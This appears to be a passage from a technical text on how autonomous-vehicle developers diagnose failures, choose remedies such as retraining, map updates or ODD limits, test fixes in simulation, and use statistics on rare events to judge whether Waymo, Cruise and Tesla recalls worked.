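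The recall, which covered 950 vehicles, followed the second of these lines. According to the defect description quoted by NHTSA, the collision detection system may make the car pull over when it should stay where it is. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, and Koopman treats the case as a functional insufficiency. The car eventually stopped because it detected abnormal wheel slip, not because it recognised that a woman was trapped. If it had not detected the slip, it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

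Koopman also objects that Exponent's standard of comparison is inconsistent. In places Exponent accepts that a machine can predict a pedestrian's movements well enough to accelerate towards her, but elsewhere it excuses the machine for not predicting a collision that happened in full view. In any investigation, the "correct output" in the replay depends on what investigators expect of the system, so they should settle that before they look at the log.

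Cruise had organisational failures both before and after the crash. Koopman argues that the company had removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person on board could have prevented the dragging. That is very likely true, although the Tempe crash shows that a person on board does not always prevent harm. The later failures delayed an accurate account of the injury but could not have caused it. The car first sent remote staff a three-second video and then a 14-second one, neither of which included the dragging. Cruise initially recorded a minor collision.

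By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In meetings that day, staff played or tried to play the full video for officials without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The report due after 30 days was the first to mention that the car had moved again.

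## Turning causes into changes to software, data and maps

Engineers often have several possible repairs to choose from after an investigation, as they did after the Cruise crash in San Francisco. The choice depends on what went wrong, how many similar cases each repair would cover, and how long the cars would have to drive without it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | What speaks for it | Time needed |
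|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor has moved | Recalibrate | Removes the cause, though a loose bracket will slip again | Hours per car |
| The raw data contains no trace of the object | Change the hardware | Better software cannot recover what no sensor recorded | Months to years |
| Each sensor's list is right but the merged list is wrong | Correct the fusion or tracking rules | A small change that engineers can test by itself | Days to weeks |
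| The raw data contains the object but the network misses it | Add training data and retrain | Can also help with similar objects elsewhere | Weeks |
| The road has changed | Update the map | Exact, but helps only at that place | A day or so |
| Perception will stay unreliable for some time | Make the planner more cautious | Covers misses whose cause nobody has found | Days to weeks |
| Failures cluster in recognisable conditions | Restrict the operational design domain (ODD) | Works before anyone understands the cause | Hours |

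The times are rough estimates. Public dates exist mainly for software changes and ODD limits, because US recall reports include a chronology.

A wrong diagnosis can waste weeks of work. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Adding pictures of floods to the training data would have done little, because the car had detected the water. A better estimate of the water's depth or a rule to stop when in doubt might have helped.

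*DriveFoundry* (2026), which describes a training loop for driving models, makes similar distinctions within the data. If the model never generates the right manoeuvre as an option, it needs new examples. If it generates the right manoeuvre but ranks it too low, people review how the labels score the consequences. If it generates an infeasible manoeuvre, people check the recorded facts of the scene.

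### Limits come before repairs

Three Waymo recalls show how much faster a company can restrict its cars than repair them.

| Problem | Limit on operation | Software change |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May |
| Freeway construction zones, 18 May 2026 | Next day | 16 to 29 June |
| Passing stopped school buses, first known event on 22 September 2025 | None listed | 5 to 17 November |

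After the flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. These limits are more dependable than an ODD rule that the car must enforce with its own sensors, because they do not rely on the car recognising water, but they also keep cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that drove between cones into closed lanes because they failed to recognise a construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo improved how well its cars recognise these zones and gave the zones higher priority. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in one, and gave remote staff more ways to help.

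Using several remedies at once makes sense when the events have several causes, but then it is hard to tell which remedies worked. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again that autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Waymo took its cars off freeways again while it worked on a new remedy.

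### A bus that drops out of view

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to the company's account, quoted by InsideEVs, the car had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the software kept predicting the bus's movement from the expected movement of the hidden front section. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late.

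Cruise traced the problem to a software release of 12 January and had updated every affected car by 25 March, two days after the crash. Two days is too short for a full round of collecting data and retraining, so the repair was probably a change to the rules or a return to earlier behaviour. In a related case, a Waymo car followed a police officer's traffic directions, but something then briefly hid the officer and the car had a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

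Retraining is the better remedy when the network itself fails. For illustration, suppose a car is waiting 8 m behind a stopped bus whose plain white back fills most of the camera image. The detector loses the bus for two seconds, although the lidar still records hundreds of points on it.

One clip is not enough to train on, so engineers search the fleet's logs for large vehicles that disappeared from the list of detected objects while close ahead, with nothing blocking the view. If 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day and stop behind a bus once every 20 hours of driving, the fleet has 15,000 such encounters a month. If the detector loses the bus in 2% of them, that gives 300 cases.

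Searching for rare scenes would not find these cases, because the lost bus is a common object that the detector handles badly. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores the rarity of each element of a scene as roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of images and n the number that contain the element. An element in 100 of 100,000 images scores 6.9, and one in half of them scores 0.7. The paper adjusts the score of a whole image for the length of its list of elements, so that a street with many ordinary objects does not score as unusual.

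An offline model can label the bus using the later frames, in which it drives away and its full shape comes into view. Because the bus was standing still before that, the model can place the same box in the earlier frames, corrected for the car's own movement. If the car's position estimate drifted by half a metre in between, the box will be half a metre out. The model should also mark frames in which no sensor could detect the object, because training would otherwise reward the detector for guessing.

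Engineers need to balance the failure cases against ordinary training data. Suppose they keep 200 of the 300 cases for training. At 20 affected frames each, these add 4,000 frames to a training set of a million, or 0.4%, which may barely change the network. If engineers raise the share to 5%, each bus frame appears about 13 times as often as an ordinary one, and the network may memorise those 200 buses. The training set also needs similar scenes without a bus, such as a white wall at the end of a street, or the network may start to report buses that don't exist.

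The 100 remaining cases, used for testing, should come from different streets and days than the training clips, since neighbouring frames of one bus are nearly identical. If the retrained network finds the bus in all 100, its true miss rate on similar cases is below 3%, at 95% confidence. Some of the improvement may be luck, because engineers chose these cases after the old network failed on them, and almost any retrained network would get some of them right. Retraining the same network without the bus clips shows how much the clips contributed.

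The new network must also handle everything that the old one did. Suppose it corrects 120 failures in a library of 10,000 scenes and introduces 40 new ones. The overall score rises by 0.8 percentage points, but if one of the 40 involves a child at a crossing, the new version should not go on the road.

Meanwhile, engineers can change the tracker so that it keeps a large stationary object on the list until a sensor confirms that the space is empty. That change could be ready much sooner and would still be useful after the retraining.

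### How much mining helps

Collecting rare cases helps, but the gain over an equal amount of randomly chosen data can be small. In *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, Tsujimoto (2025) looked for unusual objects in nuScenes images, had a vision-language model describe them, and added scenes with bicycles and motorcycles to the training data of a lidar detector. The study measured the detector's performance by average precision.

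| Training data | All classes | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 39.6 | 4.3 | 24.8 | 54.7 |
| Random 20% | 43.3 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 59.7 |
| Random 10% and 10% with rare objects | 44.0 | 7.8 | 31.2 | 59.9 |
| Random 10% and 10% with bicycles or motorcycles | 44.7 | 11.2 | 34.6 | 58.1 |
| All the data | 56.3 | 37.4 | 55.3 | 66.2 |

These results are best compared with the random 20%, which used the same amount of data. Searching for two named classes improved both by more than three points, while searching for rare objects in general barely changed them. Tsujimoto stresses that a fifth of the data gave 80% of the full score, but a random fifth gave 77%. The detector also got 1.6 points worse at finding buses. That could be chance variation between training runs, but a team working on bicycles might not look for this kind of side effect.

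Rare objects can also be generated. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) replaced common objects in training scenes with generated rare ones and reports an average improvement of 34.75% in detecting cyclists. Percentages like this are hard to interpret without the starting value. Tsujimoto's bicycle score, for example, rose by 49% but reached only 11.2.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, created whole events instead. Their models take in camera images and output a planned path. The team reconstructed 140 nuScenes scenes in 3D and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, between 1.1 and 2 seconds before the car would reach them. For each scene, they also made a control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

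They trained the models in five rounds. After each round, they measured how often the model failed at each of four difficulty levels and produced new scenes for each level in proportion to its failure rate. If the failure rates were 60%, 40%, 20% and 5%, for example, the next 400 scenes would be split 192, 128, 64 and 16. The training mix also included ordinary driving and some scenes from earlier rounds, so that the model would not forget what it had learned.

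| Model | Collision-free rate before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1% | 57.9% |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0% | 76.5% |

These results come from 20 street scenes that were not used for training or for choosing between versions. With the same amount of training, the method had a collision rate 10.1% lower than the strongest alternative. So most of the gain probably came from simply training on such scenes, and less from choosing them by failure rate.

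The models learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, but they still braked weakly after the pedestrian appeared. In effect, training on the data made them more cautious near places where someone might be hidden, which is useful but does not show that they got better at detecting pedestrians.

On a full-size car, ReCogDrive passed safely in four of five runs after the training, compared with one of five before. If the training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. A skill was harder to teach to a model that had already been trained on another. After stop-sign training, AutoVLA stopped before the line in 89.7% of cases when the training started from the original model, but in only 59.9% when it started from the version already trained on pedestrians.

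### What companies say about their loops

Waymo and Tesla both describe a cycle in which they turn failures from driving into training data, then use tests to decide what goes back on the road. These are the companies' own accounts, some of them second-hand, and neither company appears to have published how many failures its automated evaluation misses.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) summarises how Waymo uses the cases that its Critic model has flagged in more than 100 million driverless miles. Waymo puts them into a simulator and trains its driving software on them by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a score. Waymo's own *WOD-E2E* (2025) explains how the company searched its logs to build a public data set of difficult scenes. It sorted the logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris on the road, then combined hand-written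 rules with models that interpret images and text. The rules rely on automatic labels for objects, tracks and the map.

Waymo's recall reports describe what people do in this process. In the school-bus case, field monitoring found the first event, and engineers later investigated a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. A Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. After validation, Waymo installed it on the fleet in stages over 12 days. A separate Safety Board then decided on a recall.

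Tesla's loop relies on customers' cars and on the triggers, automatic labelling and shadow testing that Karpathy described in 2021. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reports more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. At 150 MB per second and an average of 30 mph, that driving would produce about 160 million terabytes of data. Tesla can't have kept it all, so what it learns from the fleet depends heavily on which clips the triggers save.

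### Three ways to test a change

| Test | What the software receives | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded sensor data | Checking whether a detector now finds an object | The recording cannot react if the car would drive differently |
| Sensor simulation | Artificial images, laser points or radar echoes | Checking the whole chain, from detection to braking | Artificial data can be easier or harder than real data |
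| Error injection | A list of objects with deliberate mistakes | Checking how much harm a perception error would do | The result depends on how realistic the mistakes are |

Replay is well suited to testing a fix for the lost bus, because whether the bus is in a given frame does not depend on what the car does next. It is much less suited to testing a planner, because recorded traffic cannot react to the car's new behaviour. If the new software brakes earlier, the recorded vehicle behind may pass straight through the simulated car.

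In sensor simulation, the surroundings can respond to the car. Luo and colleagues rebuilt their scenes with Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small coloured blobs fitted to recorded images. Software can then draw the street from positions the camera never occupied and add objects to it. An engineer could place a bus at 50 stops and let the car approach each one. The images usually get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, so a large swerve is harder to test than braking in lane.

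In error injection, the engineer skips the sensors and corrupts the simulator's true list of objects before it reaches the planner, for example by deleting the bus for one second. This shows whether the car would hit the bus if the detector missed it again, which matters because training cannot remove every miss. Error injection can also measure lost safety margin in runs without a crash. In the simulated crossing by Nascimento and colleagues, injected errors reduced the average minimum distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 m.

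The injected misses should span consecutive frames, as real ones do, instead of random single frames. Nascimento and colleagues mention error models that learn such patterns from recorded data. They also point out that some models can only alter objects that exist in the scene and so never produce a phantom car.

### Where simulation and reality part

A simulator can miss real failures and produce failures that would not happen on the road. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both problems using a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested two driving systems. One used separate stages to detect obstacles with lidar and plan a path, and the other used a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. The table shows how many runs failed.

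| System and track | Real car | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

A team that relied on the simulator would have approved the lidar system, which crashed or left the track in half its real runs, and rejected a camera network that drove the same track without failing. The network was trained on real images, and it probably did poorly in the simulator because the artificial images differed from them.

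Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The planner completed all eight runs, in simulation and on the real track, so perception had caused the failures. The simulator also overestimated by 30% how far the car travelled for a given throttle setting, but this mattered less.

The numbers are small and the simulator was much simpler than those of large developers, so the failure rates do not apply to road cars, but developers can still use the method. They can repeat a sample of their simulated tests with a real car on a closed track and count how often the outcomes match for each kind of failure. Adding virtual obstacles to the real sensor data makes the track tests safer, because the car can hit a virtual bus without damage.

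### Labels that repeat the mistake

The offline model that labels the clips can share the detector's weakness. Suppose it also misses the bus in 30 of the 300 cases. Those clips enter the training data with the label "no bus", and training reinforces the detector's mistake. If the same model also labels the test cases, a retrained detector that still misses one bus in ten could score 100%, because the test labels would contain the same errors.

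No public study appears to have measured how often this happens in a driving fleet. Waymo's search rules could have a similar gap, because a rule that searches the automatic labels for cyclists will miss any who were not labelled.

The remedy is evidence independent of that kind of model. People can label a random sample of the clips, and finding 20 errors in 200 clips would put the true error rate between about 6% and 15%. Lidar points that belong to no labelled object are also worth checking. In *DriveFoundry*, a reviewer who finds an error corrects its source, which may be the labels, the rules or the model that produced the labels. If the reviewer corrected only the one label, the labelling model could repeat the mistake.

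### Passing the test without improving

Even correct test cases lose their value if developers use them too often. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that would each pass 80% of cases in the long run, and tests each on 200 cases. If their results vary independently, the best version will pass about 85% by luck, and the team that picks it will believe it has gained five points. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that repeated decisions of this kind gradually fit a model to its test set. It recommends renewing the set from time to time and keeping a separate one for reporting final results. Luo and colleagues used one set of scenes to choose between versions and another to report results.

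A library of past failures contains only what has already gone wrong, so a change can pass every test in it and still cause a new kind of failure. Waymo's school-bus recall is an example. A long-standing feature was meant to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes treated cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

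Neither part was obviously wrong by itself. Testing the new predictions against recorded traffic could have shown an improvement, but only a test of the whole car beside a stopped school bus would have revealed the problem. The cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, with no collisions. After changing one module, engineers need to test every behaviour that uses its output, including those they did not mean to change.

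### When the car learns to stop for everything

A training loop that counts only collisions will reward a model for braking unnecessarily, because stopping is the easiest way to avoid a collision. When Luo and colleagues left out the control scenes without a pedestrian, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, compared with 76.5% in their best ordinary result, because the model had learned to brake whenever it met this type of scene. With the controls included, unnecessary braking never exceeded 1.3%.

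Training on disengagements carries the same risk, because a takeover shows that a person was worried but not what worried them. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reason matters. They reviewed 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt two kinds in a simulator, with 100 cases of each: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and an overtaking vehicle cutting in.

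To find the cause of a failure, a model trained on the driving software's past experience predicts where each road user could be a moment later. If a road user appears somewhere the model gave a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour was new to the software, and the cause starts at that moment. Training then varies what the other road users do around that moment, so that the software does not just memorise one recording. The training used fewer than 5% of the cases. The remaining outcomes in the table follow from the published collision and successful-pass rates.

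| Training | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist: crashed / stuck / passed | Cut-in: crashed / stuck / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded event | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Cause starts at a random moment | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| Cause starts at the identified moment | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

With plain replay, the software never got stuck but crashed in almost half the tests. Zhou and colleagues explain that recorded road users cannot react to the car, so the software adapts to one particular sequence of movements. With a randomly chosen reason, it crashed less but often failed to move. Starting from the moment of the takeover brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had already happened by then.

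Zhou and colleagues' method clearly reduces excessive caution, but their conclusion that it prevents the problem is too strong. A car that gets stuck in 18% of encounters with a pedestrian or cyclist would block a lot of traffic. They also chose the two kinds of event in advance and gave the software the exact positions of everyone around the car, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work in a car that has to detect the pedestrian first.

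Their method also identifies takeovers that need no change to the driving policy. It correctly classified 92.5% of 2,400 ordinary driving frames, although these were only a substitute for real takeovers by nervous drivers. In another test, where the car's perception system had missed rubbish on the road, the method correctly ruled out a driving policy fault in 94.7% of 600 frames. Those cases should still be added to the detector's training data, but not the planner's, because a planner trained on them would learn to stop when its input shows an empty road.

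## Checking that a change worked

Tests before release can show that a change corrects the recorded failures without breaking what worked before, but not how often the cars will meet the same situation on the road or what the change does in situations nobody recorded. Developers can learn that only from driving, and this takes a long time because serious failures are so rare.

Before releasing a change, a developer should write down what result would count as success, how much driving the test will need, and what result would mean withdrawing the change. A team that checks the failure count every week and stops as soon as it looks good will often stop during a chance dip in failures.

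### Counting events that seldom happen

Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving N miles without a failure is then e^(−rN). This probability falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so after N miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. After ten million miles without a failure, the rate is therefore probably below one failure per 3.3 million miles.

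If the old software failed once per million miles, it takes 3 million miles without a failure to show that the new version is better, and 30 million to show that it is ten times better.

If some failures still occur, engineers can compare their number with the number expected at the old rate. Suppose they expected ten.

| Events that occur | Chance of so few if nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 33% |
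| 6 | 13% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.005% |

Four events would be fairly good evidence that the change helped, but poor evidence of how much. The 95% interval for the underlying average runs from 1.1 to 10.2 events, so the change may have prevented nine in ten failures or almost none.

The table also assumes that engineers know the old rate exactly. If "ten" is just the count from the month before, it may have been high by chance. When 14 events fall at random into two equal months, the second month gets four or fewer about 9% of the time, not 3%.

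Failures can fall after a change that did nothing, because engineers often make changes after an unusually bad month. Suppose a failure happens five times a month on average. It will happen ten or more times in about 3% of months, so a company that tracks 30 kinds of failure, each this common, can expect roughly one such cluster every month. If engineers release a change after a cluster, the next month will average five failures even if the change has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A longer baseline reduces the problem.

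Small counts can also make a real improvement hard to detect. If a change halves the average number of events from ten to five, four or fewer will occur only 44% of the time. To detect a halving 80% of the time, a fleet needs to drive far enough to expect about 20 events at the old rate.

### What can pass for an improvement

A failure rate can fall without any change in the software. Suppose cars fail ten times per million miles in cities and once per million on freeways. If the share of city driving drops from 80% to 40%, the overall rate falls 44%, from 8.2 to 4.6 per million miles.

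| What changed | How it misleads | Better comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Easier roads lower the average | Separate rates for each type of road |
| Weather or season | Fog failures disappear in summer | Failures per hour of fog |
| Fleet size | Failures rise from 10 to 15 while mileage doubles, so the count rises but the rate falls by 25% | Failures per mile or per encounter |
| Reporting | A new definition or less publicity lowers the count | One definition, applied to old and new events alike |

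The strongest check is to run the old and new versions at the same time in randomly chosen cars, so that both drive the same streets in the same weather. This is unsuitable if the old version is too dangerous to keep on the road, and the trial may end too soon to show a difference. Waymo installed its school-bus correction over 12 days in November 2025, after a period in which its cars had received about one related citation every four days. At that rate, the whole fleet would have received about three during the installation. If half the driving had been on the new software, that half would have had about a one-in-four chance of receiving none, even if the software was no better.

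### Measures that respond sooner

Engineers can get an earlier answer by counting something that happens more often than crashes or citations. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that tests one of those claims. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been harmed.

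| Safety claim | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| The tracker keeps every vehicle close ahead on the list | Tracks lost per hour within 30 m, with nothing hiding the vehicle |
| The protection level covers the position error | Share of independent position checks in which the error is larger |
| The car slows down in time for fog | Seconds between the loss of visible range and the start of braking |
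| The car stays stopped for a school bus | Early departures per 1,000 stopped buses |
| Remote staff interpret scenes correctly | Share of wrong answers in a random sample of their replies |

Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and lose one such track per hour, for a total of 10,000 lost tracks a day. If the losses were independent, the daily count would typically vary by about 100, so a 10% drop would stand out within a day. Real lost tracks cluster at certain places and times, so the comparison takes longer, but it still requires far less driving than waiting for crashes.

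An indicator can improve without the car becoming safer. If engineers let the tracker keep every object for three seconds longer, fewer tracks will disappear, but its list will also contain more objects that have already left. Engineers should count these phantom objects as well as lost tracks. They also need to check that the indicator predicts harm, for example by testing whether cars brake late more often when running software versions that lose more tracks.

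Choosing the thresholds is difficult too. Selva Kumar used the principles of UL 4600 to derive indicators for position, object detection, planned paths and overall behaviour from a list of safety arguments. In simulation, the indicators raised false alarms and missed hazards, and Selva Kumar concluded that the thresholds needed tuning to test results and to the particular driving system. This tuning is risky, because a team that raises a threshold until the alarms stop is no longer testing the safety claim.

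Both main standards on this subject cover the period after release. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should plan field monitoring before the vehicle goes on sale. They must look for hazards and triggering conditions that their analysis missed, and for changes in the surroundings, such as new traffic rules. They then assess the risk of each finding and decide whether to change the function or restrict its use. Under UL 4600, developers should feed road data back into the safety case. If the data cross a threshold, they investigate and, if necessary, correct the safety argument as well as the software. Neither standard sets a single number of problem-free miles that proves a repair worked.

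### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned the prediction change described in the previous section. After that change, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo car as blocking a stopped school bus, so the car drove on. The recall report published by NHTSA does not attribute this to perception. The correction stopped the car from prioritising getting out of the way, and the same release contained other improvements around school buses.

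Waymo finished installing its software update to stop illegal school bus passing on 17 November. On 5 December, the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from Texas authorities, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if no car had received a citation in those 18 days, the true rate could still have been one every six days, compared with one every four before the update. Showing a tenfold reduction would have taken about 18 weeks without a citation.

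Mileage is a poor measure of exposure here because a car can drive all summer without meeting a school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, according to CarScoops, which puts the 12 citations at about 0.8 per million miles. The relevant rate is violations per stopped school bus encountered, which Waymo could calculate from its logs.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query is not a finding against the company. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. The total is hidden in the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted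 Came After the* (2026).

Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the violations continued, but the fix may still have had an effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Assuming NHTSA's count covers both periods, the daily rate of incidents fell by about 80% if 51% of them came after the fix, but more than tripled if 95% did. NHTSA has the numbers needed to tell these cases apart but has not made them public.

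Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, says that 19 violations in Austin, Texas, came after the update. But according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025), the count in the school district's letter starts at the beginning of the 2025–26 school year, weeks before the update. The district had documented 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

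One of these later incidents had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

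The November correction could have worked as designed and still not have prevented this event. To judge a repair, engineers need to count events by cause as well as by outcome. If violations from the original cause have stopped but others continue, the repair worked but the safety claim is still false. The remedy here might be to change how remote staff see the scene, or to add a rule that one person's "No" cannot override a visible stop arm.

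Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. At the old rate, it would have received roughly 30 by November, even allowing for the summer holidays, so chance cannot explain the absence. But a violation leads to a citation only if a police officer or a camera records it and an authority pursues it, whereas NHTSA is counting incidents.

Both accounts could be true if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026. In that case, the improvement probably came from something after the recall fix, such as a later release or new instructions for remote staff. According to Wilson, Waymo also argues that the recall process does not suit software that companies improve continuously. Frequent updates help the company respond, but they make it harder to tell which change worked.

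### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The counts for April and May come from the June recall report, and the later counts come from press accounts of the November filing.

| Date in 2026 | Vehicles involved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Freeway limits until cars had better information about closures |
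| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway limits again, then new software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | An update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | No freeway driving |

Waymo changed something after each of the first three groups of events, but cars entered closed lanes again each time. The June recall counted as complete once every car had the new software, which shows only that Waymo installed it.

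The filings name failed recognition as part of the problem here, but not for the school buses. According to the June report on the NHTSA website, the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs. The report attributes the May events to wrong priorities "and/or" failed recognition, so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had a perception failure. For the autumn events, Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers both recognition and the decision that followed it. Wilkins credits the phrase to California's Department of Motor Vehicles but links to the NHTSA recall report.

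The 13 events in April and May happened on only three days, so they are not 13 independent failures. One badly marked closure can mislead every Waymo car that passes it that night. The formulas above would then make the evidence look stronger than it is, both when events occur and when they stop. It would be better to count the closures the fleet encountered and report the share that every car stayed out of.

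Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June. In the spring, vehicles had entered closed lanes on three days out of 38, a rate that would give about eight such days in the 14 weeks to the end of September. If none had occurred in those weeks, the new software would have looked like a clear success. A change of routes, more roadworks or a later software release can reverse such a result, so monitoring has to continue after a repair first appears to have worked.

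News reports gave conflicting figures for the size of the November recalls. Rivers reports 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while one report collected by The Machine Record gives 3,871. That matches the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. The reporter probably reused the June number, so 4,488 is the better figure for November.

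Waymo described the November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety and said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Eleven autumn events without a collision are too few to settle that disagreement, because the chance of a collision per event could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

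Waymo's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways. This should prevent almost all further events, but it also stops the company from collecting evidence about whether the software has improved. Waymo can use closed tracks, simulation and test drivers to prepare to return to freeways, but it will then need to start counting closures again.

### Tesla and unexpected braking

NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y on 16 February 2022. By then it had received 354 complaints, and the investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). NHTSA described the problem as unexpected activation of the brakes that may cause rapid deceleration. A phantom object could cause this, but so could a wrong speed limit in the map or a fault in the brake controller, so the description alone does not establish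 a perception failure.

By 4 May, complaints had risen to 758, according to a letter to Tesla from NHTSA (2022). They had been arriving at about five a day. The total was 1,182 when the agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, so the rate after the letter averaged only about two a week.

This almost 20-fold fall in complaints is not a reliable measure of how much the rate of unexpected braking changed. News of the investigation probably prompted owners to report earlier events, which would have raised the count in spring 2022. In later years, some owners may have got used to the braking, turned off the feature or decided that another complaint was pointless. Software updates may also have made the braking less frequent. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of unexpected braking events per mile with the feature switched on, for each software version.

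Complaints to a regulator also capture only a small share of incidents. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 25,731 incidents from the manufacturer, nearly 22 times as many as the agency received directly. It lists no crashes or injuries among 695,000 vehicles. If the reports were complete, the rule of three would put the risk of a crash below about one in 8,600 incidents. But they may be incomplete, because a driver whose car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind may report a collision without mentioning the automation.

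NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That is a reasonable judgement about harm given those figures, but it does not show that Tesla found or removed the cause. Phantom braking can also become less frequent because a car's detector has become less sensitive to real objects.

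### The overall crash record

A fleet can have a recurring failure and still crash much less often than human drivers. The 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes that Waymo reports covers all causes over 220 million driverless miles. Rivers cites a company figure of 95%. According to The Robot Report, Waymo's safety chief has also said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%.

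These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on how well the human benchmark matches the streets, times and weather in which its cars drive. A poor match could easily shift the result by several percentage points, but only an extremely poor one could account for a difference this large. The total of 220 million miles is also too small to show much about the rarest outcomes. At the average US rate used earlier, that distance would bring about 2.4 fatal crashes, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 9% of the time.

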